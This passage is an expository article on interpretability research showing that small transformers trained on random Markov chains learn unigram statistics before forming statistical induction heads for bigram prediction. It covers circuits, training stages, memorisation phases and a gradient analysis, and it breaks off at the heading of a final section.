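# Why transformers trained on random Markov chains learn unigram statistics before bigram statistics, and whether the early stage helps or delays

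## The task, the three predictors and the two-layer circuit

A transformer is a kind of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols, or tokens, and gives each possible next token a probability. Today's large language models are transformers, and much of their usefulness comes from in-context learning, the ability of a trained model to pick up and continue a pattern that occurs only in its input, without any change to its parameters. It is hard to watch this ability form in large models, so several research groups train very small transformers on artificial sequences instead. Markov chains are a convenient source of such sequences. A Markov chain is a random process that moves among a fixed set of states, with probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current one.

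Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on sequences from freshly drawn Markov chains. For a long stretch of training, the networks predicted from how often each token occurred in the sequence (unigram statistics). Only later did they learn the right method, which predicts from how often each token followed the current one (bigram statistics). It is not obvious why the networks learn unigram statistics first, or whether this helps or delays learning bigram statistics. Both answers depend on the details of the task and of the circuit that solves it.

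### Next-token prediction and attention

At every position in a sequence, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The cross-entropy loss is the average of this penalty over positions and sequences, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The penalty is 0.693 nats for a probability of one half, zero for a probability of one, and infinite for a probability of zero. For each batch of sequences, gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each parameter and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

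Each position has a vector that initially encodes only the token at that position. An attention layer moves information between positions. For a given position, it computes a score for that position and every earlier one, based on the contents of the two vectors, the distance between them, or both. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, which yields positive weights that add up to one. The layer then takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, passes it through a linear map, and adds the result to the given position's vector. The weighted average is a plain average if the scores are equal, and close to a copy of one vector if that vector's score is far above the rest. A second attention layer repeats the operation on the updated vectors, and a final linear map turns the result into a prediction.

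Edelman and colleagues use two such layers, each with a single attention head (one set of scores and weights). They omit the multilayer perceptrons, the small networks that usually process each position after an attention layer, because the task does not require them. Adding perceptrons made training slightly noisier, but the model behaved similarly overall.

### The in-context Markov chain task

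The chain has S states and a transition matrix P, where P_ij is the probability that state j follows state i. Each training sequence uses a new P, whose rows are drawn independently from a flat Dirichlet distribution, the uniform distribution over all lists of S non-negative numbers that sum to one. With two states, the probability a of staying in state 1 and the probability b of staying in state 2 are therefore independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. The first token comes from the stationary distribution π, which a further step of the chain leaves unchanged (πP = π), and the chain generates the remaining tokens up to length T. In the long run the chain spends a share π_i of its time in state i. Edelman and colleagues work mostly with two or three states and sequences of 100 tokens. Their loss covers every position, so the network also has to predict early in the sequence, when it has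 seen few tokens.

Each sequence comes from a different transition matrix P, so storing a particular P in the parameters doesn't help with the next sequence. Training can instead teach the network a procedure for estimating the transitions from the sequence itself. Even a perfect procedure leaves some loss, because the next token is random even when P is known exactly. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies a variant in which all training sequences come from a fixed set of K matrices over ten states. A network can do well on this variant by memorising the set when K is small, and the variant becomes the present task as K grows without limit.

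### Three predictors

Suppose the network has received the tokens x_1, …, x_T and has to predict the next one. The uniform predictor gives each of the S states the probability 1/S. The unigram predictor gives state j the probability n_j / T, where n_j is the number of times j has occurred so far. The bigram predictor also uses the current token, i = x_T. In its simplest form, it gives state j the probability c_ij / N_i, where c_ij is the number of times j has directly followed i so far and N_i is the number of transitions out of i.

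Plain counting goes wrong on short contexts. If j has not yet followed i, the estimate is zero, and the first such transition makes the loss infinite. Bayes' rule supplies the repair. The flat Dirichlet prior on row i, after the transitions in the context, becomes a Dirichlet distribution with parameters c_i1 + 1, …, c_iS + 1. Its mean gives state j the probability

(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + S).

This amounts to counting as if each possible transition had already occurred once. The resulting prediction is very close to optimal, but not exactly so. Edelman and colleagues point out that the formula assumes the first token is drawn uniformly, whereas in their experiments it is drawn from π. Since π depends on P, the first token gives a little evidence about P that the formula doesn't use, but the difference becomes negligible as the context grows. The unigram predictor has no equally simple Bayesian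 version, because the stationary distribution of a random P has no simple description at a finite number of states. That distribution approaches uniform as the number of states S grows, so token frequencies become less useful for prediction.

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, place the two counting rules in one family. Their k-gram estimator takes the last k − 1 tokens of the context, finds every place where the same k − 1 tokens stood in the same order with a token after them, and counts those next tokens. Written out, with l running from k to T:

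p_k(j) = (number of l with x_l = j and (x_{l−k+1}, …, x_{l−1}) = (x_{T−k+2}, …, x_T)) / (number of l with (x_{l−k+1}, …, x_{l−1}) = (x_{T−k+2}, …, x_T)).

For k = 1 there is nothing to match, so every position counts and the formula reduces to the unigram predictor. For k = 2 it is the bigram predictor without smoothing. Larger values of k suit chains in which the next state depends on several preceding tokens.

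A short sequence makes the differences concrete. In a plain-language account of their work, Edelman and colleagues give an example from a three-state chain which, with the states renamed A, B and C, runs

B A B B C A C B B A B B B B C.

The uniform predictor gives each state one third. The sequence has three As, nine Bs and three Cs, so the unigram predictor gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The current token is C, which occurred twice before, once followed by A and once by B. Plain bigram counting therefore gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the smoothed version gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The chain produced A next, so the unigram predictor did worse than the uniform one on this token, although it does better on average.

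### How much each predictor can gain

How large that average advantage is depends on the chain. With two states the stationary distribution is

π = ((1 − b) / (2 − a − b), (1 − a) / (2 − a − b)),

and for a long context, where the counts have settled, the three losses follow directly. The uniform loss is ln 2. The unigram loss is the entropy of π, that is, −π_1 ln π_1 − π_2 ln π_2. The bigram loss is the average of the entropies of the two rows of P, with weights π_1 and π_2. No predictor can go below it.

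| Chain | π | Uniform loss | Unigram loss | Bigram loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, b = 0.6 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.395 |
| a = b = 0.9 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| a = 0.9, b = 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

In the first chain, predicting from token frequencies alone closes about 65 per cent of the gap between uniform guessing and optimal prediction. The second chain is doubly stochastic, meaning that the columns of P sum to one as well as the rows. Its stationary distribution is therefore uniform, so token frequencies carry no information and only the transitions can improve on uniform guessing. In the third chain both rows of P are the same, so the tokens are independent draws and the unigram predictor is optimal.

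The influence of the current state on the state n steps later shrinks as λⁿ, where λ = a + b − 1 is the second eigenvalue of P. In the three chains, λ is 0.5, 0.8 and 0. The flat Dirichlet distribution produces chains of all these kinds, and almost every draw falls between the extremes, so that using state frequencies improves prediction and using transition probabilities improves it further.

Edelman and colleagues plot loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true transition probabilities, which is the cross-entropy minus the part that no predictor can remove. On that scale, the three predictors have losses of 0.298, 0.106 and 0 on the first chain.

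### Two layers, step by step

A single layer of attention cannot easily compute the bigram prediction. To predict what follows C, the network has to give weight to the positions just after earlier Cs. But the vector at each of these positions enters the first layer encoding only the token there, not the one before it, so the network has to add the previous token's identity to the vector before it can pick out these positions.

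Edelman and colleagues write out weights for two layers that do this. Each position has a vector of 3S entries in three blocks, which hold, in order, its own token, a copy of the preceding token and the output.

In layer one the scores depend on distance alone. The position one step back gets a score δ and all others get zero; this δ is the strength of the previous-token attention. At position t the preceding token then receives the weight

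e^δ / (e^δ + t − 1).

At position 100, this weight is 0.01 for δ = 0, about 0.60 for δ = 5 and above 0.99 for δ = 10. As δ grows, the average that the layer writes into the second block approaches an exact copy.

Layer two compares each position's copied token with the current token. A position scores β if the two match and zero otherwise, so β is the strength of the matching attention. After the softmax, each matching position has e^β times the weight of a non-matching one. For large β, nearly all the weight is split equally among the matching positions, and the layer averages the tokens at those positions. The attention from the final C in the sequence above is as follows.

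| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | B | A | B | B | C | A | C | B | B | A | B | B | B | B | C |
| Copied token | (B) | B | A | B | B | C | A | C | B | B | A | B | B | B | B |
| Weight in layer two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Positions 6 and 8 hold an A and a B, and their average is the plain bigram estimate (0.5, 0.5, 0). The softmax already divides by the total weight, so the circuit needs no separate step to divide by N_i. Position 1 has no predecessor and can attend only to itself, so it copies its own B. If the current token were B, this would count as a false match, but one such error matters little in a long context.

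Edelman and colleagues call the circuit a statistical induction head. Induction heads, already known from large language models, raise the probability of whatever followed recent occurrences of the current token. The statistical version returns the whole distribution of tokens that followed it. A trained network may implement the circuit somewhat differently from the hand-written construction. When Gibson and colleagues traced the connections in a transformer with perceptrons, they found the same copying and matching, but much of the information passing between the two attention layers went through the first perceptron, which the hand-written construction doesn't have.

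### Why uniform attention already counts tokens

When β is zero, every position gets the same score in layer two and hence the weight 1/T. The average of the tokens at all positions is then n_j / T for state j, which is the unigram predictor. This requires no copying or matching, only a final map that passes the average to the output. A new network with small weights has nearly equal scores everywhere, so its attention layers compute something close to this average before training.

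Gibson and colleagues make this point more precise by tracing the four paths that information about a token can take to the output of a two-layer network without perceptrons: directly, through layer one only, through layer two only, or through both. The direct path carries only the current token, so it amounts to predicting a repeat. When attention is uniform, the other three paths all estimate the token frequencies, although the path through both layers favours early tokens somewhat because it averages a series of running averages. At the start, therefore, three paths provide the unigram predictor and none provides the bigram predictor.

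The minimal model that Edelman and colleagues analyse mathematically can also produce all three predictors, using different settings of the same few parameters. It replaces the first layer with a vector v of look-back weights and the second with an S × S matrix W, and it drops the softmax from layer two. Each position adds to the score of the state it holds, and W determines how much, based on the current token and the tokens fetched by layer one. With W at zero, the output is uniform. With v at zero and equal positive entries in W, every position adds the same amount, so the output is a count of tokens, which gives the unigram predictor. Neither of these predictors needs anything from v. The bigram predictor results when W is the identity matrix and v strongly favours one step back, because the output then counts the transitions out of the current token.

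### What such circuits can represent

Intermediate values of β have a meaning of their own, which D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, worked out. If layer one copies exactly, a matching position has the weight e^β and any other position the weight 1, so the prediction for state j is

(n_j + (e^β − 1) c_ij) / (T + (e^β − 1) N_i).

At β = 0 this is the unigram predictor, and as β grows it approaches plain bigram counting. In between, it mixes the two, giving more weight to the bigram part when the current token has occurred often and to the unigram part when it has not. Soft matching therefore acts as a form of smoothing. For the sequence above and e^β = 10, the three probabilities are 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09, so C no longer has probability zero.

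This smoothing differs from the +1 rule, but the circuit can also implement that rule if every sequence begins with a special marker token. Suppose the marker's vector spreads its mass evenly over the S states, and layer two gives the marker S times the weight of a match. The marker then adds exactly one count to each state, and the output becomes (c_ij + 1)/(N_i + S) in the limit of large β. D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on chains over five tokens in which the next token depends on the last two. With the marker, the networks used these extra counts to come close to the optimal smoothed predictor. Without it, they used soft matching instead.

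For chains with longer memory, the circuit must match several preceding tokens at once. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, describe a generalised induction head that weights an earlier token by how similar its predecessors are to those of the token to be predicted, and show that a transformer can implement it. The obvious construction uses a separate first-layer head for each step back, and a later one uses single heads but needs three layers. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough for a chain of any order, provided that there are perceptrons and layer normalisation (a rescaling of each vector) between them. The first layer combines the preceding tokens into a single average, using weights in powers of three to preserve their order. The perceptron then reconstructs the matching code for the current context, and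 the second layer compares the codes.

The same paper cites a result that a one-layer transformer cannot solve the induction task unless its vectors are exponentially larger than those of a two-layer one. Consistent with this, Edelman and colleagues saw no notable improvement beyond the unigram level in one-layer networks, with or without perceptrons, even after training them on about eight times as many sequences as the two-layer ones.

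None of these constructions guarantees that gradient descent will find the weights it uses. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves convergence for chains in which the next state depends only on the current one, but for a procedure that trains the look-back weights of layer one first, freezes them, and then trains the matching strength of layer two. The proof doesn't cover Edelman and colleagues' experiments, where both layers start out uninformative and have to learn at the same time.

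## The stages seen in training

In the experiments of Edelman and colleagues, the loss dropped quickly to the level of the unigram predictor, hardly moved for a long time, and then dropped quickly again, almost to the level of the bigram predictor.

The networks were tiny, with vectors of 16 entries. Each update used 64 new sequences and a learning rate of 0.00003. The optimiser was AdamW, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Each plotted run covered about 125,000 sequences, or just under 2,000 updates, and took less than ten minutes on one small graphics card.

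### Measuring which predictor a network uses

The loss alone can't identify a predictor, because many different wrong predictions lead to the same average loss. Edelman and colleagues therefore also compared the network's output with that of each predictor on the same sequences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(q ‖ p) = Σ_j q_j ln(q_j / p_j),

where q is the predictor's distribution over next states and p is the network's. The divergence is zero only if the two agree. Take the sequence of fifteen tokens from the previous section, for which the unigram predictor gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A network with exactly this output would be at a distance of 0 from the unigram predictor, 0.12 from the smoothed bigram predictor and 0.14 from the uniform one. The experiments average such distances over many sequences and measure them at the last token, where the context is longest.

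The test loss uses the same formula, with the true row of P as q. Even the smoothed bigram predictor has a test loss slightly above zero, since 100 tokens don't determine P exactly. As a rule of thumb, each free probability estimated from T tokens adds about 1/(2T) nats to the loss. A transition matrix has S(S − 1) free probabilities, so with T = 100 the loss is roughly 0.01 nats for two states and 0.03 for three.

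### Two drops and a plateau

At first the network's output is close to uniform. Its loss then falls almost immediately to that of the unigram predictor. For two-state chains drawn from the flat Dirichlet distribution and a long context, the average loss on this scale is about 0.21 nats for the uniform predictor and about 0.08 for the unigram predictor, so counting tokens removes about 60 per cent of the avoidable loss.

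The drop to the bigram loss comes much later. In a run with three states, Edelman and colleagues place the formation of the induction head at around 92,000 sequences, or about 1,400 updates. The loss stays on a plateau for most of the training before that point.

Early in training, the network's output moves closer to both the unigram and the bigram predictor, but on the plateau it is much closer to the unigram one. At the second drop in the loss, the distance to the bigram predictor falls while the distance to the unigram predictor rises. The rise shows that the network has replaced one method with another, because a network that was only getting better at everything would not move away from a predictor it had already matched.

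Edelman and colleagues repeated the three-state experiment with ten random seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the training data. All ten networks went through the same two drops. The length of the plateau varied somewhat, so the order of the stages is much more reliable than their timing.

One-layer networks show only the first of these drops, whether they use absolute or relative position encodings. A two-layer network on the plateau therefore does no better than a one-layer network, although its architecture allows a better method.

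However, a model that can represent the unigram predictor won't necessarily spend long near it during training. In the first version of their paper, Edelman and colleagues trained a minimal model that could represent it but spent little or no time near it. The model in the published version shows two clear stages, but it applies a softmax to the look-back weights, starts them at zero and uses a smaller learning rate, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these changes matter.

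### What changes inside the network

Early in training, both layers spread their attention evenly. By the end, they have the attention patterns of the statistical induction head. The terms "bigram stage" and "formation of the induction head" therefore refer to the same stage, the first describing the model's output and the second its mechanism.

The attention weights in layer one begin to change while the loss is still flat. In a two-state run, the layer at first gives every distance a weight of about 0.01, as expected from even attention over 100 positions. After 64,000 sequences, no distance has more than a few hundredths, but odd distances get more weight than even ones. Edelman and colleagues find this alternation shortly before the drop to the bigram loss. It is curious because the correct circuit needs to look back only one token. By the end of the run, nearly all the weight is on the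 previous token.

Attention maps are less informative about layer two. Its scores compare the current token with whatever layer one has copied. As long as layer one copies an average of all earlier tokens, the copied content is nearly the same at every position, so layer two's attention stays nearly even whatever its weights are. Layer two might therefore have already learned to match tokens without the map showing it. Edelman and colleagues warn of this problem and say the evidence on which layer learns first is less clear for full transformers than for the minimal model.

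### Longer memory

Edelman and colleagues tested whether the same order of stages appears when the next token depends on the previous two tokens instead of one. They used three tokens, so each sequence has nine rows of next-token probabilities instead of three. They gave the network three attention heads per layer and sequences of 200 tokens. It matched the uniform, unigram, bigram and trigram predictors in turn, with plateaus between sudden drops. The bigram predictor, which is the end of training in the original task, was an intermediate stage here.

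Their networks with one head per layer did no better than the bigram predictor. In the published version, Edelman and colleagues add that Rajaraman and colleagues (2024) later got a single head per layer to work with sufficiently long training. A network that seems to have stopped learning may therefore be on a very long plateau, so a failure to reach the next stage does not prove that the network can't reach it. For one-layer networks, though, there is also the theoretical result on how large their vectors would need to be.

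Varre and colleagues extended this to sequences in which the next token depends on the last three. The test loss again plateaued at the losses of the k-gram estimators. They also tracked individual heads in a simplified two-layer network with two heads in the first layer. The training sequences had 32 tokens from an alphabet of five, and each next token depended on the last two. On the first plateau, both heads attended evenly to all earlier tokens, which gives the unigram predictor. On the second, both attended to the previous token, which gives the bigram predictor. Finally, one head moved to the token two steps back, and the network became a trigram predictor. An ordinary attention-only transformer followed a similar path, except that on the second plateau one of its heads sometimes did not yet focus on any one position.

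With transition probabilities drawn at random in this way, the token two steps back is no less important for the prediction than the previous one. Yet across five seeds, no network attended to the token two steps back before it had attended to the previous one. Varre and colleagues conjecture that the previous token is easier to use because layer two has it available as the current token, without any copying. To match on it, layer one has to copy just one token at each earlier position, whereas matching on the token two steps back would require copied tokens on both sides of the comparison.

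The number of stages depends on the architecture as well as the data. When Varre and colleagues added perceptrons to the network, only one intermediate plateau remained, at the unigram loss. A single head then learned to attend to both of the last two tokens, and the network went from unigram to trigram prediction without a plateau at the bigram loss.

### More states

The unigram stage is harder to see when the chain has more states. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains with eight states, they had to lengthen the sequences from 100 to 200 tokens before the unigram predictor differed visibly from the uniform one.

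A rough calculation explains why. With eight states, the stationary distribution is usually close to uniform, so knowing it exactly would improve on uniform guessing by only about 0.05 nats, compared with about 0.36 for knowing P exactly. The predictor also has to estimate seven free frequencies from the context. By the rule of thumb above, the estimation error reduces this gain by about 0.035 nats at 100 tokens, which is most of it, and by half as much at 200.

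The bigram predictor needs longer sequences too. It must estimate 56 free probabilities, and 100 tokens contain only about twelve transitions out of each state. Edelman and colleagues put the required length at roughly the square of the number of states.

Their networks plateaued before the final drop at both lengths, so the plateau and the unigram stage are not quite the same thing. A network can stay on the plateau for a long time before it finds the bigram predictor, even when using token frequencies has helped it very little.

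### Training on a fixed set of chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) followed the stages in the variant with a fixed set of K training chains. Gibson and colleagues reproduced their findings using ten-state chains and a two-layer transformer with perceptrons.

A network that memorises the set still has to work out from the context which chain is running. If P^(k) is the k-th matrix and all K are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives it a weight after the context of

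w_k ∝ Π_ij (P^(k)_ij)^(c_ij),

and the probability of state j after the current state i is Σ_k w_k P^(k)_ij. This is the memorising bigram predictor. The memorising unigram predictor identifies the chain from state frequencies alone, so w_k ∝ Π_j (π^(k)_j)^(n_j), but it still predicts with the stored transitions. Memorising works with a shorter context, because choosing among K known matrices is easier than estimating 90 free probabilities from scratch. It fails on any chain outside the set.

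To tell memorising from counting, Gibson and colleagues averaged the distance between the network and each predictor over test sequences, half from the K training chains and half from new chains. They found four phases, which depend on K and on how long the network has trained.

| Predictor | Number of chains K | Time in training | How the network computes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Any | Early | Layer one averages over the sequence, and the first perceptron turns the result into a prediction |
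| Memorising unigram | Below about 94 | After the unigram stage | Layer one averages over the sequence, and the perceptrons recall a stored matrix |
| Bigram | Above about 94 | After the unigram stage | Statistical induction head |
| Memorising bigram | Below about 7,000 | Last | Layer one fetches the previous state, layer two averages broadly, and the second perceptron recalls a stored matrix |

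With few chains, the network moves from the unigram predictor to the memorising unigram predictor, and then gradually to the memorising bigram predictor. With more than about 94 chains, it switches abruptly from the unigram to the bigram predictor, and the time of this switch no longer depends on K. The plateau of the original task thus appears here too if the set of chains is large enough.

The boundary near K = 94 appears to come from competition between two circuits. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with K = 94, which differed only in their random seeds. Some formed an induction head early and others had not formed one after 50,000 updates, with few cases in between. When the researchers slowed the learning of previous-token attention, the boundary rose by a factor of about two. When they gave the second perceptron the identity of the chain, which makes memorising faster, it rose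 by a factor of ten. The first change did not alter the architecture, so a limit on what the network can represent does not explain that shift. Once one circuit predicts better, the network relies on it more, and the other receives a weaker training signal.

For K between about 94 and 7,000, the bigram stage is temporary. The network first learns to count transitions, which works on any chain, but later memorises the training set and gets worse on new chains. The time before memorisation grows steeply with K, roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)². The upper limit of 7,000 is extrapolated from this growth, while an estimate from the share of chains the network memorises gives about 5,000. The limit is hard to confirm directly because the loss keeps falling slowly, and a network that seems stable might still memorise with more training.

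These experiments also show that a network's output alone is limited evidence of how it makes predictions. With ten states, both unigram predictors are fairly close to uniform when K is large, so output close to one of them is weak evidence that the network uses it. The case for a unigram phase is stronger because Gibson and colleagues also traced the circuit and found that layer one averages the whole sequence, while the current state plays almost no role. They also found that when they forced layer two to attend evenly, which rules out an induction head, networks with about 100 entries per vector still went through all four phases. Such a network can store the transition counts in a single averaged vector, from which the second perceptron reads the relevant row. In networks with perceptrons, bigram output therefore doesn't prove that there is an induction head, although one does form in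 the unrestricted transformer.

### Natural text

Language models also learn simple statistics before more complex ones, but these are usually statistics of the whole training corpus. According to Varre and colleagues, Nguyen (2024) found that large language models first capture simple n-gram patterns and then progressively more complex ones. A corpus unigram predictor gives a word the same probability in every document, whereas the unigram predictor in the Markov task counts only the tokens in the current sequence. In the Markov task, every state is equally frequent when averaged over all chains, so the corpus unigram predictor is the uniform predictor. A language model that learns word frequencies before word pairs is storing corpus statistics in its parameters, which is compatible with the order seen in the Markov task but doesn't test it.

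Evidence about in-context statistics is more relevant. Edelman and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found that both small and large transformers improve abruptly at in-context learning, and who linked this improvement to induction heads. The improvement resembles the drop to the bigram loss, but it does not show that the models were counting the tokens of each document beforehand. Bietti and colleagues (2023) studied an artificial task that combines corpus and in-context statistics. All sequences come from the same Markov chain, except that certain trigger tokens each have a successor that is fixed within a sequence but changes between sequences. The network has to store the general transitions and look up the trigger tokens' successors in the context, and it again learns in several stages. Finding the unigram stage in a language model would require comparing its predictions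 during training with token counts from the current document, after accounting for what the corpus statistics already predict. Edelman and colleagues leave stage-wise learning on natural language to future work.

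## First explanation: one layer cannot learn until the other has

The statistical induction head needs copying in layer one and matching in layer two, and neither helps without the other. At the start of training, gradient descent can therefore improve only what reduces the loss while both are missing.

Edelman and colleagues argue that this fixes the order of learning. Layer one receives a signal to look one step back only after layer two has acquired a weak tendency to match. In the meantime, the network predicts from token counts. They base their argument on a calculation of the first two steps of gradient descent in the minimal model.

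### The minimal model in full

Let v_n be the look-back weight for n steps back, so that v_0 belongs to the position itself and v_1 to the previous token. Let W(m, l) be the entry of W for current state m and fetched state l. After the tokens x_1, …, x_T, the model gives state i the score

f_i = Σ_t 1[x_t = i] · Σ_n v_n W(x_T, x_{t−n}),

where t runs from 1 to T, n runs from 0 to t − 1, and 1[x_t = i] is one if position t holds state i and zero otherwise.

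The first version of the paper uses the look-back weights v_n directly, so the score is linear in v. Its bigram setting has v_1 = 1 and W equal to the identity matrix, and its unigram setting has v_0 = 1 and every entry of W equal to one. All other look-back weights are zero in both settings. The published version passes v through a softmax, so the look-back weights are positive and sum to one. The linear version is easier to follow step by step, but the softmax version makes the dependence between the layers stricter.

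For the linear version, Edelman and colleagues replace the cross-entropy with a margin loss, which penalises each wrong state unless its score is at least a margin Δ below that of the true next state. They make Δ so large that the penalty never reaches zero. Minimising the loss then means raising the score of the true next state relative to the average score, and the expected gradient has a closed form for two states.

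### Step one: a diagonal in W, and no useful signal for v

All entries of W and v start at the same small positive number c. For a single chain and a long sequence, the gain in W(m, l) is proportional to

π_m π_l (P_m1 − ½)(π_1 − π_2).

The product of the last two factors is positive if the state that usually follows m is also the more frequent state overall, which means token counts are a good predictor of what follows m. The first two factors give more weight to frequent states.

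For example, the chain with a = 0.9 and b = 0.6 has stationary distribution (0.8, 0.2). After state 1, the product of the last two factors is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. After state 2, it is −0.1 × 0.6 = −0.06, which is negative because state 2 usually repeats even though state 1 is more common. Multiplying by the state frequencies gives 0.154 for W(1, 1), 0.038 for W(1, 2), −0.010 for W(2, 1) and −0.002 for W(2, 2). The mirror-image chain, with the two states swapped, is equally likely in training. Averaged over the two chains, each diagonal entry gains 0.076 and each off-diagonal entry gains 0.014.

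Over all two-state chains drawn from the flat Dirichlet distribution, the averages are 0.045 on the diagonal and 0.011 off it. The diagonal entries therefore grow about four times as fast as the off-diagonal entries, and W begins to move towards the identity matrix that the bigram predictor requires.

This growth, the first move towards matching, is a by-product of learning from token frequencies, not a result of detecting transitions. With v still flat, every position fetches roughly the same mixture of states, so a larger W(m, m) multiplies all the token counts by a larger factor when the current state m is frequent. That helps because counts predict better after frequent states. Chains with a uniform stationary distribution contribute nothing to this leading term, since π_1 − π_2 is zero for them.

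Layer one gets a much less useful signal. As long as W is uniform, raising v_n adds equally to the score of every token that has at least n tokens before it, whatever those tokens are. The gain in v_n can therefore reflect only how well token counts predict, multiplied by the number of position pairs involved:

gain in v_n ∝ 0.114 × (T − n)(T − n + 1)/2.

The factor 0.114 is the average probability that two distant tokens of the same sequence agree, about 0.614, minus the 0.5 expected by chance. The rest is a quadratic curve that falls with distance. It is highest at n = 0, the current token, because every position can attend to itself, while the first position has no predecessor. The curve gives the previous token no special advantage. With 100 tokens, v_1 gains 2 per cent less than v_0, and v_50 gains about a quarter as much as v_0.

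A uniform W combined with a v that favours the position itself is exactly the unigram setting of the linear model. Edelman and colleagues conclude that while W has moved little, layer one learns slowly and is also biased towards the simpler predictor. They believe the same mechanism, perhaps in a different form, produces the unigram stage in transformers.

How long this lasts depends on scale, because the gain in W grows with the square of the sequence length, while the gain in v grows only linearly. The paper's numerical check uses c = 0.02, a learning rate of 0.03 and 100 tokens. With these values, the leading terms of a single step take the diagonal of W from 0.02 to about 0.067 and the other entries to about 0.032, so W is already far from uniform. No entry of v rises above 0.024. A long unigram stage requires much smaller steps in W, which is consistent with the short time the linear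 model spent near the unigram predictor.

### Step two: the diagonal singles out the previous token

After step one, W is the sum of a uniform part and a diagonal part. The uniform part gives v the same quadratic signal as before. Because of the diagonal part, raising v_n now also adds to the score of every token n places after an earlier occurrence of the current state, which for n = 1 amounts to counting transitions.

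For long sequences, the strength of this new signal for v_n is the average over chains of

Σ_m π_m² Σ_i (Pⁿ)_mi (P_mi − ½),

where (Pⁿ)_mi is the probability of state i occurring n steps after state m. In the softmax version, the corresponding expression replaces P_mi − ½ with P_mi and (Pⁿ)_mi with (Pⁿ)_mi − π_i. The two differ by the same amount, 0.091, at every distance.

| Model | Current token (n = 0) | One step back | Two steps back | Three steps back |
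|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in v | 0.102 | 0.125 | 0.089 | 0.105 |
| Softmax applied to v | 0.011 | 0.034 | −0.002 | 0.014 |

The previous token comes first in both rows. The first version of the paper has a sign error here. It gives the value for one step back as (7 − 10 ln 2)/2 + (5 − 8 ln 2)/6, which is −0.057 and would put the previous token last. The second term should be (8 ln 2 − 5)/6, twice the integral that the paper evaluates correctly in step one. The sum is then 0.125, so the previous token still comes first.

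In the linear model the lead is modest, and after two steps v is still far from the sharp preference that the circuit needs. Edelman and colleagues reach the bigram predictor in two steps only by switching to specially chosen chains for the second one. From here on, however, a sharper v improves the signal for W, and a stronger diagonal in W increases the signal for v. If v already picked out the previous token alone, the same kind of calculation would give gains in W of 0.063 on the diagonal and −0.006 off it, so W would grow towards the identity without the uniform part growing too. This feedback between the layers would explain why the second drop in the loss is so abrupt once it begins.

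### With a softmax, the dependence is exact

In the linear model, layer one receives an unhelpful signal before layer two has learned. It receives no signal in the version Edelman and colleagues published, which uses the cross-entropy loss and starts with both W and v at zero. The gradient of v is proportional to W, so v doesn't move in the first step. W gains a uniform part and an identity part, with the same values as before, 0.045 and 0.011.

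The uniform part still gives v no gradient, because the look-back weights now sum to one and shifting weight from one distance to another leaves a uniformly weighted count unchanged. The gradient comes only from the identity part, which produces the lower row of the table, where the previous token's coefficient is about two and a half times the next largest.

After a large enough second step, the scores are a weighted sum of transition counts and token counts. For two states, transition counts get about three times the weight of token counts, because the identity part of W is 0.034 and the uniform part is 0.011. The model still contains the unigram predictor, with a stronger bigram component added to it.

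The softmax version also gives a reason why the first drop in the loss is fast and the second slow. The gradient of W grows in proportion to the sequence length T. The gradient of v grows only with the logarithm of T, and it is multiplied by the identity part of W, which is small at first. The proof therefore needs a much larger step size for v than for W to learn v in a single step. An ordinary training run with one learning rate would need many steps to learn v.

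Edelman and colleagues extend the result to any fixed number of states, but for an artificial mixture of doubly stochastic chains and chains in which all rows of P are equal. This mixture separates two signals that random two-state chains combine. Nearly all of the first-step gradient comes from the chains with equal rows, where only frequencies matter, and this gradient starts layer two's learning. Layer one then learns in the second step, when nearly all of the gradient comes from the doubly stochastic chains, where only transitions matter.

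### Why odd distances grow too

The table also explains the alternation in layer one's attention. The coefficient for three steps back is larger than the one for two steps back. Further out, odd distances still have larger coefficients than even ones, but the gap shrinks.

The reason is the sign of λ, the second eigenvalue. A chain tends to stay in the same state if λ is positive and to alternate if λ is negative. One or three steps after an A, a chain that tends to stay is probably at A and an alternating chain is probably at B, so looking three steps back is a weaker version of looking one step back. Two steps after an A, both kinds of chain are probably at A. As a prediction of the state right after an A, this is correct for a chain that stays and wrong for one that alternates. The two kinds are equally common in training, so the gains and losses roughly cancel. The influence of a state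 after n steps fades as λⁿ, so the advantage of odd distances also fades as the distance grows.

Edelman and colleagues derived the pattern from the linear model, then found it at the shortest distances in transformers. For the comparison, they averaged layer one's attention over tokens, which loses little because the attention to each distance was similar for all tokens during most of training. In the published version, they say only that they believe a careful analysis of the second step would recover the pattern. The coefficients in the lower row of the table show the pattern for two states, at least to leading order.

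The alternation matters as evidence because it depends on layer two. With a uniform W, the signal to layer one is a smooth curve in the linear model and zero in the softmax model, so neither signal favours odd distances. If the same holds in a transformer, layer one can favour odd distances only after layer two has begun to match. The alternation would then be indirect evidence that some matching is present before layer one has found the previous token, when layer two's attention maps cannot reveal it. It would not show how strong the matching is or when it began.

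### Evidence from other models

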